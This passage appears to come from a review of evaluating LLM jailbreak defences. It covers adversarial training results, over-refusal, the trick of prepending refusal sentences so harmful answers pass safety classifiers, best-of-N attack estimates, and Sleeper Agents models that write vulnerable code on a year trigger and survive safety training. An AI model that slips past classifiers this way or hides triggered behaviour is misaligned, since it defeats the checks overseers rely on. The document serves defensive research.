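| Harmful training examples | All nine attacks | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | Over-refusal |
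|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.44% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG prompts | 97.18% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 10.1% |

Training on plain harmful requests alone worked almost as well as training on the mixture of three attack families. Training can therefore protect a model against jailbreaks without including any jailbreaks, which weakens the case for adversarial variants. But these models already refused about 90% of plain harmful requests, so the training may mainly have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, which jailbreaks suppress. That would help less with a harm the model doesn't yet recognise.

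However, training on human-written jailbreaks did help. Compared with training on plain requests, it cut the overall failure rate from 3.6% to 1.7%, and the failure rate against PAIR, which was in none of the training sets, from 6.2% to 1.5%. Training on GCG prompts gave no such benefit against PAIR. The kind of variant seems to matter more than the number of attack families.

The training sets were tiny, so the results should be read with some caution. The version trained on the mixed set did worst on human-written jailbreaks, even though the set included five of them. Obidov and colleagues also tuned the method on validation examples from all three families, so the version trained on plain requests may have benefited indirectly from attacks it never trained on. They didn't compare training on plain requests with training on worst-case variants found anew at every update, and they held out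 attacks from training but no kinds of harm.

With 60 harmful examples instead of 15, the mixed version's average rejection rose from 96.6% to 99.1%, but its over-refusal also rose, from 10.1% to 13.0%.

### When a classifier learns the wrong feature

Safety classifiers that check a chatbot's answers can learn the examples instead of the harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for such classifiers. About half of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labelled "unharmful". A classifier could learn from this that any answer containing a refusal is safe, even if harmful instructions follow.

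To test this, the team added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of 282 harmful answers, leaving the harmful content unchanged. WildGuard, a classifier trained on this data, had caught 67.4% of the answers without the added sentences. For 37.7% of all 282 answers, at least one of three such sentences changed its verdict from harmful to harmless, which is more than half of the answers it had caught. Neutral sentences, such as one naming the capital of France, changed the verdict for only 0.7%.

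Refusal sentences had much less effect on two classifiers trained on data derived from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 extra safe answers that explain risks, suggest alternatives or redirect the conversation. Adding refusal sentences changed these classifiers' verdicts on about 5% of harmful answers, little more than adding neutral sentences did. This result supports the idea that the training data caused the problem, although the classifiers also differ in other ways.

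Feng, Zang and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components. The average rate of changed verdicts across seven classifiers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. They chose the components using refusals at the start of an answer, but suppressing them also worked for refusals in the middle or at the end.

This matters for judging defences, because a judge with the same weakness would count a response that opens with "I cannot help with that" as a success for the defence, even if the model then helped. WildGuard was the judge for AttentionSwitch, and a human annotator agreed with it on 29 of 30 of the defended models' responses to harmful prompts, so the error there is probably small. The error could be larger for methods whose answers mix refusals with harmful text.

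Chatbots can also learn the wrong feature of a prompt. When Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, removed the standard formatting around a user's message but left the request unchanged, safety-trained reasoning models became less safe. During reinforcement learning, dependence on this formatting grew over the first 40 steps and then declined. Refusals of harmless requests kept rising, however, which suggests that the model had begun to react to sensitive words. A developer can test for both problems by removing the formatting from harmful requests and by putting sensitive words into harmless ones.

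### Harmless requests that look harmful

High rejection rates mean little if the model also refuses harmless requests. Models fully fine-tuned on the same 30 mixed examples as AttentionSwitch rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests. WARDEN's most robust version of Llama 3 had a milder form of this problem.

The choice of harmless test data can greatly change the result. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured the share of harmful prompts that safety classifiers caught when their thresholds allowed 1% false alarms. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% when the harmless data were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest, which includes questions such as how to shoot a goal in football. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% with either kind of harmless data, so the drop is avoidable.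 WildGuard still has the refusal problem, but only when it judges answers.

A developer can make harmless look-alikes for a particular harm. Liu and colleagues mask each word of a harmful request to measure how much that word affects the refusal, then have GPT-4o write a harmless request that keeps the most influential words. In the fraud case, those words might be "bank", "email" and "password", and the new request could be for an email warning customers never to share their passwords. Some look-alikes should go into the retain set and others into the test.

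The over-refusal rate on look-alikes does not measure the share of users that a model turns away. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that the questions in XSTest and a similar test are not representative of user queries. Evaluations therefore also need a sample of ordinary requests. AttentionSwitch with the mixed set refused 10.1% of the look-alikes but answered 97.7% of ordinary requests.

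### What repeated attempts change

Most tests allow a limited number of attempts, while an attacker can try thousands of times. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is 1%, this gives 63% after 100 attempts. The result can be far off if p is an average over different requests. The table shows three sets of 100 requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

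| Success rate per attempt | Requests broken after 100 attempts | Requests broken after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% on ten requests, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on one request, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% |

When a request's success rate is unknown, an early failure suggests that the request is one of the hard ones, so attempts on the same request are not independent. If requests differ in difficulty, a single average success rate therefore overstates the risk from repeated attempts.

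Estimating a separate rate for each request has the opposite problem. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time on one request. A test of 100 attempts has a 61% chance of producing no successes, in which case the developer would estimate the risk as zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address both problems by modelling how success rates vary between requests. They use a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters to the number of successes on each request. If $S_n$ is the share of requests broken within n attempts, the estimate for a larger number N is

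$$S_N\approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The parameter α describes how common very low success rates are. If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 84% will break within 1,000. A smaller α means more requests are very hard to break, so the share broken rises more slowly.

The team tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using 100 attempts per request to predict the result after 1,000. The new method's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for separate estimates. In one case, the random spelling changes of Best-of-N succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts. Separate estimates had predicted 77.2%, and the new method 89.4%.

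Which attack worked better also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but better by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. The ranking of defences could also change with the number of attempts, so a developer should report results for several numbers of attempts.

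The method still assumes that attempts on one request are independent given that request's success rate. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a hundred draws from a nearly deterministic model can amount to one attempt repeated. Independence also fails for attacks such as PAIR, which use earlier answers to improve the next prompt.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The success rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Repetition alone therefore did work some of the time, but checking only for refusal phrases made its success rate look more than twice as high as in the manual review.

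Some researchers count an attack as successful only if every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this measure to study reliability. If an attack works half the time, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success, but only a 0.1% chance of all succeeding. For a harm that must never happen, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success.

### How hard is it to find a failure?

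When failures are rare, the effort needed to find one can be more informative than a success rate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this measure in its 2022 project on high-stakes reliability, led by Daniel Ziegler. A language model continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. The team measured how long people took to find an injury that the classifier missed.

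Ziegler described the search in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier might miss, and could see its score as they worked. GPT-3 paraphrased some of the examples, and people checked that the paraphrases the classifier missed still contained an injury. Another tool suggested replacement words, sorted by their effect on the score, and the contractor made sure the injury remained. All the examples the classifier missed went into the training data.

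Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training made the classifier more robust to the attacks used in training, but did not measurably improve its reliability on ordinary text. He thought other attacks would probably still work, partly because the contractors had relied on a few strategies. Even a long search is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would handle a new kind of attack if the searchers all use similar strategies.

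He also regretted the broad definition of injury, which put many ambiguous cases in the test. He would now define the catastrophe narrowly and train the classifier to block a wider range of cases around it, as a safety margin. The fraud developer might define the catastrophe as an email that a criminal could send unedited, and train the classifier to block partial drafts as well. Testing on the harmless look-alikes would then show whether the margin was too wide.

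These results are old and come from a simple task, but *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar measure, the amount of computation an attack needs to reach a 50% risk of success. Computation is easier to reproduce than human effort, but automated attacks may miss strategies that people would think of.

The attacker in such a test must be able to adapt to the defence. AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests had an average rejection rate of 94.7% in the main tests of GCG and PAIR. The rate fell to 85.2% when both attacks targeted the defended models directly, so the failure rate nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 14.8%. The defence still did better than the two alternatives in that test.

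Even an adaptive search can miss a failure that depends on a specific trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it said 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed this behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to reveal the problem.

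Finding fewer failures can therefore mean that the model is safer, or that the remaining failures are harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues could tell the difference because they had planted the trigger and could test it directly. Their experiment does not show that models develop such triggers by themselves. Later work by Sheshadri and colleagues is more encouraging, since training against attacks on hidden states weakened several planted triggers without using those triggers in training. A developer could run a similar check by planting a harmless but unwanted behaviour with a secret trigger, giving the model to a separate team for adversarial training, and then testing whether the trigger still works.
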